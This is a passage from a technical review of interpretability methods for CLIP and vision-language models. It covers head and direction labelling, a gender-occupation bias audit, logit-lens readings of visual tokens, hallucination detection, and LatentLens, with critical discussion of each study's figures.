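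Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, but it isn't quite, because its correction for the modality gap uses an average over a large set of photographs. The weights also show only what a head could write, so a strong direction may hardly matter if real images seldom contain its reading direction or the head seldom attends to the right patches. When $u_i\cdot z$ is negative, the head writes the opposite of $v_i$. The label describes only one end of each direction, and the choice of end is mathematically arbitrary.

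To evaluate the labels, the team had a language model rate how well each set of concepts fitted together. SITH produced more coherent sets than a standard method that only minimises the error, and more accurate approximations than listing the nearest concepts. But the third step favours concepts that resemble each other, so some of the coherence comes from the method itself and doesn't show that a direction has a single meaning. The effect on CLIP's accuracy is more informative. When the team rebuilt the last layer's writing directions from the chosen concepts, accuracy on several datasets hardly changed, even though the reconstructions were imperfect.

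They also repeated the Waterbirds experiment with single directions. A language model rated, out of 5, how strongly each of the 4,096 directions in the last four layers related to background or location. They then set the strength of every direction rated 3 or more to zero.

| ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed (average of five runs) | 72.0% | 45.1% |
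| Whole place heads removed, from TEXTSPAN's labels | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Place directions removed, from SITH's labels | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The gap between SITH and the random control is convincing, but the 2.6-point lead over TEXTSPAN is too small to show which method's labels are better. Gandelsman and colleagues had reached 72.9% by replacing whole heads with averages instead of zeros, so how a component is removed affects the result about as much as the choice between SITH and TEXTSPAN.

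Other edits did much less. Gentile and colleagues suppressed or reversed directions related to violence, nudity and similar content, then searched with unsafe captions for the corresponding safe images. The right image was among the top ten results in 29.5% of searches, up from 29.3% before the edit. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3%. One likely reason is that the edit changes only the image encoder, so the vector of an unsafe caption doesn't change.

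### An audit of gender and age

Labels could also help locate a social bias. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. The encoder classified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

To find the heads involved, they averaged each head's output over all photographs of an occupation and compared it with text vectors for that occupation and for gender. They flagged a head if its output matched one gender description clearly better than the next and was also related to the occupation. As a second check, they added occupations, genders and age groups to TEXTSPAN's pool of descriptions to see whether it would select these over the general ones.

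The procedure selected four heads for gender. Replacing their outputs with averages reduced the overall association between gender and predicted occupation, measured by Cramér's V (0 for none, 1 for complete), from 0.381 to 0.362. Accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. Ten sets of random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The overall figure is hard to interpret, because the five most biased occupations average only 0.336, so it can't be a plain average over occupations. The results for doctors are clearer:

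| Heads averaged | Women classified as doctor | Women classified as nurse | Men classified as doctor | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 0.399 |
| Layer 23, head 4 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 0.237 |
| All four | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 0.212 |

One head accounts for most of the change. SITH independently links it to people, with directions for women, boys, spouses and couples, which suggests its role is broader than gender. TEXTSPAN's original labels also fit the other heads quite well. Head 2 of layer 21, whose top descriptions are photographs of a woman and a man, reduced V among doctors by 0.044. Head 14 of layer 22, with descriptions such as silver, white and the play of light and shadow, made almost no difference.

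Yasser and colleagues chose the two cut-offs for flagging heads by trying 2,400 combinations and keeping the one that reduced V most without lowering accuracy. They did this on the same photographs they used for the final result, and they did not tune the random sets in this way. The tuning probably exaggerates the reduction, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the drop of 0.019 is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random sets. A test on new photographs would show how much of the drop remains.

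Removing the heads lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 percentage points, because the signal that had made the classifier mislabel female doctors as nurses had also helped it identify real nurses. Removal therefore did not make the classifier neutral, so Yasser and colleagues recommend the method for diagnosis rather than for removing bias.

The effect was much weaker for age. Removing the three selected heads, which again included head 4 of layer 23, lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among guards, the occupation with the strongest age bias, the encoder recognised 89.3% of young people and 44.8% of older ones, and removing the heads did not change the figure for older people. Yasser and colleagues suggest that the encoder spreads age over many heads, but acknowledge that their text descriptions may be worse at detecting it. The guard result also rests on just 29 photographs of older people.

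## What does the logit lens show on the image tokens of a vision-language model?

The logit lens is easier to apply to a VLM than to an image encoder because the VLM's language model ends in an unembedding matrix. Researchers can use this matrix to score every word in the vocabulary at every image position, instead of relying on ImageNet's 1,000 class names or a hand-picked list of captions. It is less clear whether these scores are meaningful.

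In the text "The dog near the trees", the late layers at "dog" should decode to the next word, "near", rather than "dog". LLaVA-1.5 is not trained to predict the next token at image positions, and the vectors that enter the language model there are unlike word vectors. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that projector outputs don't decode to sensible words and typically have much larger norms than text token vectors. If a cat patch decodes to "cat" in layer 25, the language model's layers have moved its vector toward that word.

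LLaVA's language model receives a short system text, then the image, then the question. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) explains that the visual tokens cannot depend on the question, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The lens therefore gives the same words at the image positions whether the user asks about the cat or the sofa. Mentioning a microwave in a caption after the image can't make the word appear there either, though patches of a kitchen might still produce it. If the image came last, the visual tokens could depend on the question.

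### Does an object stay at its own patches?

A word decoded at a patch is easier to interpret if the vector there holds information about that patch. Prisma's example of a cat in a toilet suggests that the vector does hold this information, but high-norm tokens suggest that information about the image can collect elsewhere.

Neo and colleagues tested this on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. They chose images with one small target object and few others. They kept an image only if the model named the object in the original and failed to name it when noise covered it, which rules out objects the model could guess from the scene. Then they gave the model the unaltered photograph but replaced some of the projector's outputs with the average visual token from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The model had to describe the image, answer yes or no to "Is there a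 [object] in this image?", or answer one of 100 handwritten questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong.

| Visual tokens replaced | Average number | Descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 | Yes/no, LLaVA-1.5 | Handwritten questions, LLaVA-1.5 | Descriptions, LLaVA-Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33.33% | 15.38% | 33.33% | 47.46% |
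| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.79% | 51.28% | 86.67% | 82.89% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 76.92% | 64.10% | 92.22% | 89.56% |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 40 | 48.72% | 35.90% | 50.00% | 61.49% |
| Random | 40 | 2.44% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 8.51% |
| High-norm tokens | 3.1 | 5.13% | 0.00% | 3.33% | 7.63% |

Integrated gradients is a standard way to estimate how much each input contributes to an output. It adds up the output's sensitivity as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to its real value. Neo and colleagues used it to find the tokens that contributed most to the answer "Yes". Replacing 40 of these tokens harmed the model's answers less than replacing 33 tokens on and around the object, even on the yes/no question.

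The first two rows also show how far the encoder spreads information. Noise over the object always makes the model fail, because images were selected only if it did. Replacing the object's tokens after encoding makes LLaVA-1.5 fail in only a third of its descriptions. The encoder must therefore have copied much of the information to other patches, mostly to adjacent ones.

The LLaVA-1.5 scores probably come from far fewer images than the 4,318 that passed the filters. All the description scores are multiples of 1/39, or of 1/41 for random tokens, which suggests about forty images. A score of 71.79% would then be 28 of 39 images, and 48.72% would be 19. The scores for LLaVA-Phi, a related model, are consistent with a sample of more than a thousand images and rank the main conditions in the same order, so the conclusion has more support than the LLaVA-1.5 scores alone provide.

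The result for high-norm tokens is weaker than it looks, because there were only about three per image. Replacing the top five tokens from integrated gradients had just as little effect (2.56%). Small objects are also a poor test of the coarse scene information that *To Sink or Not to Sink* attributes to high-norm tokens. The ablation does show that LLaVA can usually name a small object without these tokens.

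### From "swe" to "diam"

Neo and colleagues tested the logit lens on 170 COCO images with larger objects, about half the width of the image and a third of its height. They decoded each visual token of LLaVA-1.5 after every layer and counted how many of the object's tokens had the correct class as their top word. In the best layer for each image, 23.7% of the object's tokens did on average. The best layer was usually late, averaging 25.7 out of 33.

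Choosing the best layer separately for each image inflates the figure. But the correct word had to rank above tens of thousands of others, so chance would give almost zero. On Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller VLM with a different design, the same procedure gave 6.5% on 253 images, and the peak layer averaged 25.1 of 29.

Many of the remaining tokens decode to something sensible other than the class name. On a patterned sweater, the lens gave "swe", "diam" and "cross", where "diam" is presumably the start of "diamond". On the face of a child in a go-kart, it gave "look" and "gaz". On a photograph of a switch, it gave the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean characters. Neo and colleagues found this surprising because the middle layers of Llama models, the family behind LLaVA's language model, tend to decode to English words even when the text is in another language.

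Readers have to complete fragments such as "diam" themselves, and they will do so more confidently if they can see the sweater. The published examples also combine tokens from several layers, and they show that detailed words appear but not how often. A readable word may not affect the model's answer either. In a photograph of apples, the logit lens produced number words at background tokens, but ablating those tokens left the model's description unchanged.

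Neo and colleagues suggest that transformers build up predictions by promoting words in the vocabulary, and that this also happens at image positions, even though the model isn't trained to predict the next word there. This would explain why image tokens become readable with the logit lens in the late layers.

### Scoring a word

Counting only the top word is strict, because a patch of a taxi counts as a failure for "car" if the logit lens ranks "taxi" first and "car" second. A token that decodes to nonsense may also encode the class in a form that the unembedding doesn't read, as *LatentLens* argues. Many names are split into several vocabulary entries, and Neo and colleagues don't specify how they match these, so studies that handle them differently may not be comparable.

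The simplest way to score a name that is split into several pieces is to take the highest probability among them. This favours names with a common piece. "Hot dog" is a COCO class, and if the vocabulary splits it into "hot" and "dog", an ordinary dog will give it a high score. Taking the mean reduces this problem, but it lowers the score for "suitcase" when "suit" has a high probability and the rest of the word has a low one.

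Veikherman and colleagues use ranks instead. They collect a set $T^+$ of vocabulary items for the target, including variant forms, and a set $T^-$ for its competitors. At patch $i$ in layer $l$, the score is the share of competitors that rank below the best target item:

$$s_l(i)=\frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u\in T^-}\mathbf{1}\left\{\mathrm{rank}_l(i,u)>\min_{v\in T^+}\mathrm{rank}_l(i,v)\right\}$$

Suppose the logit lens ranks "yellow" 40th, "red" 12th, "blue" 300th, "green" 900th and "black" 5,000th for a patch of a yellow car. "Yellow" ranks above three of the four other colors, so it scores 0.75. It would score 0 if the metric counted only top words.

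The rank score needs a closed list of alternatives. Veikherman and colleagues also use an annotated box around the object and train a small classifier on the scores from all layers. Combined with a second classifier for the object, the method separated supported from unsupported object-attribute pairs with an AUROC of 0.95 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The Qwen result suggests that a good deal of information can be readable even when the count of top words is low, although it comes from a newer and larger model than the one that scored 6.5%.

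### Detecting objects that aren't there

VLMs often describe objects that are missing from the image, an error known as object hallucination. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the lens to look for evidence of each object in the visual tokens. (Jiang also led the later work on untrained registers.) They define the model's internal confidence in an object $o$ as

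$$c_o=\max_{l,\,i}\ \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U h_l(k_i)\big)_o$$

where $h_l(k_i)$ is the vector of visual token $k_i$ after layer $l$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a name in several pieces, they take the highest probability among them. With 576 visual tokens and 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, $c_o$ is the largest of 18,432 numbers.

In one example, LLaVA described a man and a girl on a horse, with a dining table in the background. Internal confidence was 96.33% for the horse, 29.65% for the girl and 2.43% for the table. But a low value doesn't always mean the object is absent. When the team used the lens to classify patches, accuracy varied widely between classes. They suspected that accuracy was low for "person" because the lens tends to decode those tokens as words such as "doctor", "skier" or "girl" instead.

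They tested the measure on captions of 5,000 COCO images, using the probability that the model gave the word in its output as the baseline. AUROC for telling real objects from hallucinated ones rose from 0.47 to 0.68 in LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.55 to 0.83 in InstructBLIP, another open VLM. InstructBLIP's developers froze the language model and trained only the network that connects it to the image encoder, so fine-tuning the language model on images can't be necessary for the lens to read image tokens.

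### Editing an object out

To remove an object from the caption, Jiang and colleagues edit the visual tokens with a procedure called ProjectAway. They pass the object's name through the language model as text and save the vector $t$ of its last piece at a chosen layer. Then they subtract that direction from every visual token $h$ that has a positive dot product with it:

$$h' = h-\alpha\,\frac{h\cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

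With $\alpha=1$, this removes the direction exactly. The setting for LLaVA was $\alpha=3.5$, which reverses the component along that direction, so a component of 2 along "table" becomes 2 − 7 = −5. The edit therefore deletes the evidence for a table and also pushes the tokens away from "table".

The team edited out one object at a time, using annotations to identify the hallucinated ones. This removed 86.0% of the hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions but only 6.9% of the real ones, which fits the idea that hallucinated objects are only weakly represented in the image tokens.

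For automatic correction, they edited out every object with an internal confidence below 0.1 in LLaVA or 0.2 in InstructBLIP. Real objects that fell below the threshold by mistake did little harm, since they usually survive the edit. The results on 500 images were:

| Hallucinated objects in captions | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 532 | 512 |
| Beam search | 583 | 564 |
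| OPERA | 462 | 472 |
| Beam search with ProjectAway | 444 | 419 |

Compared with beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences and returns the best, ProjectAway cut hallucinated objects by 23.8% in LLaVA and 25.7% in InstructBLIP. In LLaVA, it produced only 18 fewer hallucinated objects than OPERA, an earlier method that penalises overconfident patterns during decoding. The method needs no training, but the layers and $\alpha$ have to suit the model, and in InstructBLIP most combinations of layers also removed real objects.

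### Later detectors

Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, compared several detectors on 5,000 images each from COCO and Objects365, which has more kinds of object. These are the AUROC scores, in per cent:

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Objects365 | MiniGPT-4, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 63.7 | 62.9 | 59.4 |
| Attention to the image | 74.7 | 64.9 | 83.6 |
| Internal confidence | 72.9 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
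| GLSim | 83.7 | 72.6 | 87.0 |

Internal confidence scored slightly higher here than in the original test on LLaVA, but output probability rose much more, from 47 to 63.7. The lens's advantage over output probability therefore fell from 21 points to 9. Park and Li attribute this to taking the maximum over patches, because one patch with a high probability for an absent object is enough to make the object seem present.

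Their own method still uses the lens to find the 32 patches most likely to show the object. It then measures how similar the visual tokens for those patches are to the model's vector for the word in the caption, and adds a second similarity between that word and the last token of the instruction. With the first similarity alone, AUROC was 78.8 when the lens chose the patches, 76.2 when cosine similarity chose them, and 66.3 when attention did. So the lens seems more reliable for choosing patches than for judging whether an object exists.

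Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, reverse the procedure by using attention to choose the patches and then decoding them with the lens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, real and hallucinated objects drew similar amounts of attention to the image in layers 20 to 27. (Attention can still work as a detector in Park and Li's comparison because that score uses layers 5 to 18.) Wang and colleagues decoded the three visual tokens that received the most attention from an object word, and accepted the object as real if a decoded word was close enough to it in meaning. For a real suitcase, they found "suit" and "lug", the start of "luggage". For a hallucinated phone, the attended patch was a blur on the ground that didn't decode to "phone". The check's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for internal confidence.

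They then masked the attended patches in the photograph and asked for a new description. About two thirds of the hallucinations disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread something ambiguous. In the rest, the object stayed in the description even though attention moved to other patches, which decoded to things that were in the photograph. A kitchen, for example, can lead the model to mention a microwave when no patch looks like one. Editing the visual tokens may do little about this second kind of error, because the wrong word comes from context.

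*Instruction Lens Score* (2026) applies the logit lens to the tokens of the user's instruction as well as the image tokens, and compares the internal confidence measured from each. The instruction tokens come after the image, so they can gather information from all of it.

### Using the lens to locate objects

The probabilities that the logit lens gives "dog" at each image patch form a map that can be used to segment the image. Jiang and colleagues took each patch's highest probability over the layers, averaged it over the tokens in the object's name, and applied a threshold. On ImageNet-Segmentation, these maps scored 54.26 mIoU, compared with 39.27 for LLaVA's raw attention. Gandelsman and colleagues' patch contributions, computed from the same CLIP encoder without a language model, scored 53.60, so the language model adds almost nothing to the quality of the segmentation.

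It does appear to change how the object is encoded. LLaVA receives its patches from a CLIP-style encoder. Lens maps for that type of encoder were inverted, but the maps inside LLaVA's language model mostly are not. This supports Schaffer and colleagues' explanation that an inverted map reflects how a patch stores information, rather than missing information.

Visual tokens could also receive the training target that they normally lack. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tune VLMs with an extra loss on the last layer's visual tokens. For a word $v$, with $P'$ the patches inside the object's box and $P$ all the patches, the loss is

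$$L=\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s\in P'}-\log p(v\mid s)+\frac{1}{|P\setminus P'|}\sum_{s\notin P'}-\log\big(1-p(v\mid s)\big)$$

It raises the probability of "cat" on the image tokens that cover the cat and lowers it on the others. On RefCOCO, where the task is to outline the object that a phrase describes, the overlap score rose from 59.4 to 67.8 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 63.2 to 71.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 61.2 and 65.1.

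Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe the untrained maps as often poor on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen's untrained maps score higher than LLaVA's in their own results. They attribute the poor maps partly to text mixing into the visual tokens. However, they describe both models as placing the image first and using one-way attention, so text from the question can't mix into the visual tokens.

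The extra loss made the maps much sharper but hardly changed scores on general questions. On VQAv2, LLaVA's score went from 78.8 to 79.0 and Qwen's from 80.5 to 80.9. LLaVA improved more on yes/no questions about whether an object was present, from 90.03% with ordinary fine-tuning to 92.40% with the extra loss. To study how an ordinary VLM represents a cat, a researcher should still use a model that wasn't fine-tuned with this loss, because a clear "cat" map in the fine-tuned model is partly a product of the loss.

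## How much does the logit lens miss, and what reads more?

The logit lens ranked the correct class first at 23.7% of an object's visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, but at only 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B. The other tokens may lack information about the object, or they may encode it in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode. *LatentLens*, by Benno Krojer and colleagues, looks for such information by comparing visual tokens with words in sentences instead of with single vocabulary entries.

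### One scheme for three lenses

A lens of this type needs a set of reference vectors $r_j$, each with a description attached. To read a visual token $h$, a researcher computes a similarity score for every reference vector,

$$s_j = f(h, r_j)$$

then takes the $k$ highest scores and reports their descriptions. The logit lens fits this scheme because multiplying by the unembedding matrix amounts to taking the dot product of $h$ with every row, and each row belongs to one vocabulary item.

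| Lens | Reference vectors | Similarity | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Rows of the input embedding matrix | Cosine | A vocabulary item |
| Logit lens | Rows of the unembedding matrix | Dot product | A vocabulary item |
| LatentLens | Saved vectors of words in sentences, from several layers | Cosine | A word and its sentence |

The embedding lens is a natural choice for visual tokens, since the projector produces vectors that take the place of word embeddings. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* tested a version called EmbedLens on COCO photographs. In the shallow and middle layers of several VLMs, EmbedLens found object labels more often than the logit lens did. But the test was lenient, because a label counted as found if it was among the top five words for any visual token. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, so each label had 2,880 chances to match.

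An embedding also has no context. The row for "stories" is the same whether the word means tales or floors of a building. Once the language model has processed "building with many stories" for a few layers, the vector at "stories" reflects the rest of the phrase. LatentLens uses vectors of this kind:

1. Run a large collection of captions through the language model and save the vectors of their words at eight layers, from layer 1 to the second-to-last stage of the network.
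2. Run the VLM on an image and save a visual token at any layer.
3. Compute its cosine similarity with all the saved vectors, whichever layer they came from, and return the five closest with their captions.

The captions are 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described individual regions of photographs. To save memory, the team kept at most 20 examples of each vocabulary item per layer. One language model's collection still takes about 13 hours to build and 26 GB to store. The resulting description can be more specific than a single word. For example, a patch of a church tower matched "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

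### Fifteen models

The team trained nine VLMs by joining each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) to each of three image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns from captions). They trained only the projector. The language models had never processed an image and stayed frozen, so they couldn't adapt to the visual tokens. The team also studied six released VLMs.

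For each model, they read 100 random patches at nine depths with all three lenses. They then gave GPT-5 five candidate words and the photograph, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and used it to check whether any of the words related to the image. They counted a visual token as interpretable if at least one word did.

Averaged over all 15 models and all layers, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. A figure for one model at one layer is based on only 100 patches and could be off by about nine percentage points, but LatentLens's average lead over the other two methods is much larger.

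The logit lens did worst in the early layers, where fewer than a quarter of the visual tokens were interpretable in all nine controlled models. It improved in the later layers of most models, reaching 60% to 80% of tokens near the end of the OLMo models. With LatentLens, the share mostly stayed between 60% and 85% at every depth, including the input. The early layers therefore did hold interpretable content, most of which the logit lens missed.

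The released models varied more:

| Released VLM | Visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | 55–62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% |

The test may partly explain Molmo's lead, because the nine controlled models followed Molmo's training recipe and used its captions. LatentLens isn't always far ahead of the embedding lens, which reached 70% on Molmo-72B.

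Even a perfect lens might not read every visual token, because about 40% of them carry no information specific to the image, according to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. Some of these are attention sinks. Others, which the paper calls dead tokens, are nearly the same for every photograph and receive little attention. Removing the sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B changed the benchmark average only from 52.7 to 52.8. Krojer's team had noticed something similar in early experiments, where the unreadable tokens often shared the same nearest words and lay in unremarkable background. The remaining 60% is close to the share of tokens that LatentLens reads in LLaVA-1.5, but this could be a coincidence because the two studies define their groups differently.

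### Visual tokens resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens also shows which layer's text vectors a visual token resembles most. In the model that joins OLMo to SigLIP, a visual token that had just entered the language model had most of its nearest neighbours in layer 8, not in the first layers as might be expected. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, no matter which layer the visual token was taken from. The team calls this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six released models, although in Qwen2-VL the leap was only to layer 4.

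This is probably because an image encoder has already mixed information from the surrounding image into each visual token before it reaches the language model. A word enters the language model as a vector with no context and changes quickly as it takes in the surrounding text. Its cosine similarity to its starting vector often drops below 0.4 by layer 4. In the controlled models, a visual token's similarity to its starting vector often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers.

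This would explain why the logit lens fails in early layers. The unembedding decodes vectors in the form they take just before the model predicts a word, and text vectors in the middle layers aren't in that form yet. A visual token that resembles those vectors will decode badly even if it represents a cat. When "cat" first appears in layer 25, the model may only have converted information that was present from the start into a form the unembedding can decode.

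A visual token can resemble its nearest text vector only weakly. In two of the models with CLIP, similarities to the nearest text vector at layer 16 clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and around 0.35 to 0.4. The saved text vectors also begin at layer 1, so a visual token could not have matched a bare word embedding, though it could have matched layers 1, 2 or 4. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the nearest text vectors constantly came from layer 16, which is a little suspicious because the same pattern would appear if that layer's text vectors lay unusually close to everything. The team found no systematic sign that a few extreme coordinates dominated the similarities, which rules out one version of this problem.

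*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* supports the leap with different evidence. It reports that the lengths of the informative visual tokens fit the middle layers better than the input, and that these tokens can be fed directly into a VLM's middle layers. Skipping the early layers should do more harm if those layers did essential work on visual tokens.

### "Couch" and "potato"

The logit lens can also mislead on photographs of written text, because it may return a likely next word instead of the word a visual token covers. At a token covering the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". In another case, the logit lens returned "Tomato", which actually was the next word in the picture.

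"Couch" describes the patch, while "potato" is a prediction of the word after "couch". The language model had learned to predict the next word in text and stayed frozen while the projector trained, so it apparently did the same at image positions. If a patch of a dog decodes to "running", that word could likewise describe the dog or continue a sentence about it.

This also helps to explain why the tuned lens doesn't work on visual tokens. It learns to reproduce the last layer's output, even if that output is a next-word guess or nonsense. The team trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million visual tokens and got these results:

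| Interpretable visual tokens, average over layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA3 with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

With OLMo and CLIP, the tuned lens improved readings in the early layers but made readings in the late layers 31 to 44 points worse, which outweighed the gain.

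### What does "interpretable" mean?

The judge's standard was generous. One suitable word among five was enough, and the judge accepted words for things visible in the patch or elsewhere in the photograph, as well as looser associations such as "peaceful" or "luxury". But roughly 65% to 75% of the accepted words named something visible in the marked region.

GPT-5 agreed with people in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68. With a yes/no question, two judges who answered at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 51% of the time here, so

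$$\kappa = \frac{0.844-0.51}{1-0.51}\approx 0.68$$

This is substantial agreement, but the people were the paper's own authors, so the agreement shows only that GPT-5 applied their standard fairly well. The standard itself may still be too easy.

Two of the team's other experiments suggest how LatentLens would score on uninformative tokens. After only 100 training steps, when the projector had learned very little, the judge accepted 11.7% of visual tokens, so the captions alone can't produce a score near 70%. In the other experiment, the team trained a projector to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. LatentLens still scored about 38%, but the accepted words were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B score no higher than that, so their 33% to 35% is weak evidence that LatentLens reads anything specific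 in them.

Some of the gap between 24% and 68% probably comes from two advantages of LatentLens that have little to do with how it compares vectors. It gives the judge whole words, while the other lenses can return fragments like "swe". Its words also all come from descriptions of photographs, while a full vocabulary includes pieces of computer code that could never describe a patch.

The score falls slowly as the caption collection shrinks. Using 1% of the collection lowered the score from 71.6% to 67.3% on three of the models, and using 0.1% lowered it to 58.4%. But all these samples come from Visual Genome, whose descriptions are mostly about objects. Nouns make up 45% to 50% of the matches, which could reflect the captions as much as the visual tokens. For medical scans, or scenes from cultures that the photographs seldom show, the collection may not contain the right description.

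The exact words matched to a token are also unstable. When the team retrained a projector with another random seed, the share of interpretable tokens barely changed, but on average only 2.5 of the top five matches were the same. In a separate test, GPT-4o rewrote the captions for 20 visual tokens to raise their similarity to the tokens, and in seven cases a different word became the top match. A match with "building" is therefore good evidence that the token encodes something like a building, but much weaker evidence that it encodes "building" rather than "facade" or "mansion".

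These results don't show that the VLM uses what LatentLens reads. A reviewer asked how anyone could know that the top matches influence the model's behaviour. In an appendix written after the review, the team concedes, "The short answer is: we don't." The team had tried setting 30% of the interpretable or uninterpretable tokens to zero and comparing the captions, but some of the language models behaved strangely and the results were too preliminary to use. The caption scores are another reason for caution, because models with DINOv2 had tokens about as interpretable as the rest, yet their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, against 6.8 for the models with CLIP or SigLIP.

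### Reading through the attention heads

An attention head transforms a visual token's content before it reaches the text positions. The logit lens omits this step, and the same omission can invert a classifier's map. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) restores the step.

They began with reading, because a picture of the letters b-i-r-d has only one correct transcription. Their procedure was:

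1. Place random English words on photographs and ask the VLM to transcribe them.
2. Apply the logit lens to the output of every attention head just before the answer, and score each head by the average probability it gives the correct word.
3. Take the top 10% of heads and add up the products of their output and value matrices:

$$L=\sum_{h\in\text{top }10\%} W_O^h W_V^h$$

4. Multiply any visual token by $L$ and apply the logit lens to the result.

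Replacing the selected heads' outputs with averages destroyed the models' ability to transcribe, while doing the same to an equal number of random late heads did less damage. The heads handle more than writing. Redirecting them to a patch of a bird's wing made Qwen3-VL-8B answer "feathers".

The combined matrix makes visual tokens readable from layer 0. Judged by the same method as LatentLens, it scored about the same on most models and 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. LatentLens's low score on that model is therefore due more to LatentLens than to the visual tokens.

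Feucht and colleagues checked the matrix's output against COCO's labels, because a matrix built from heads that output readable words might produce them from any input. The probabilities were high for objects in the photograph and low for absent ones, and random heads located objects less well. However, the matrix located objects only slightly better than the plain logit lens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap with the objects' outlines rose from 0.161 to 0.190.

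This lens also allows a causal test, which LatentLens lacks. An approximate inverse of $L$ turns a word into a direction that can be added to visual tokens. When the team replaced "tractor" with "revolver" in a photograph's tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B described a revolver modified to look like a classic car. Such edits worked best when the new concept was several times stronger than the original. They show that these directions can control a description, but they give less evidence of how much a description depends on them when the tokens are unedited.

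### Training the visual tokens to be readable

The other two responses alter the visual tokens instead of improving the readout. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tune the VLM with their extra loss, which rewards "cat" on the patches of a cat and penalises it elsewhere. They keep the unembedding matrix frozen, so the tokens have to move towards the matrix's existing directions.

They apply the loss to the last layer, where ordinary training gives visual tokens no learning signal because no later attention block can carry information from them to the text. Without such a loss, a readable word there is a by-product of training elsewhere.

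For the same reason, a word at a last-layer visual token can't contribute to the answer. Any change in the VLM's behaviour has to come from the earlier layers, whose weights the extra loss also adjusts. The results suggest that these changes are real but much smaller than the change in the maps. All the figures below compare ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that includes the extra loss:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
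|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the lens map with the object | 61.2 → 67.8 | 65.1 → 71.2 |
| Correct boxes when the model writes coordinates | 53.20% → 53.95% | 90.60% → 91.50% |
| Median error when pointing at an object, in pixels | 12.95 → 9.21 | 6.95 → 6.30 |

The maps improved by more than six points in both models, while the boxes the models wrote improved by less than one. Pointing improved more, especially in LLaVA, and on images from a different dataset. The extra loss also roughly tripled the average score inside an object's box relative to the whole image, but this is close to what the loss directly rewards.

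So the loss changes the model, and it changes the part the lens reads more than it changes the part that produces answers. This could help someone who wants a VLM with built-in maps, but it doesn't make the lens more accurate on the original model.

### Removing a text direction

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that over-alignment causes patches to decode to punctuation, articles and prepositions. In their view, training pushes visual tokens so far towards text that they take on directions common to all text, which obscure the visual detail. The usual concern about the modality gap is the opposite, that images and text lie too far apart.

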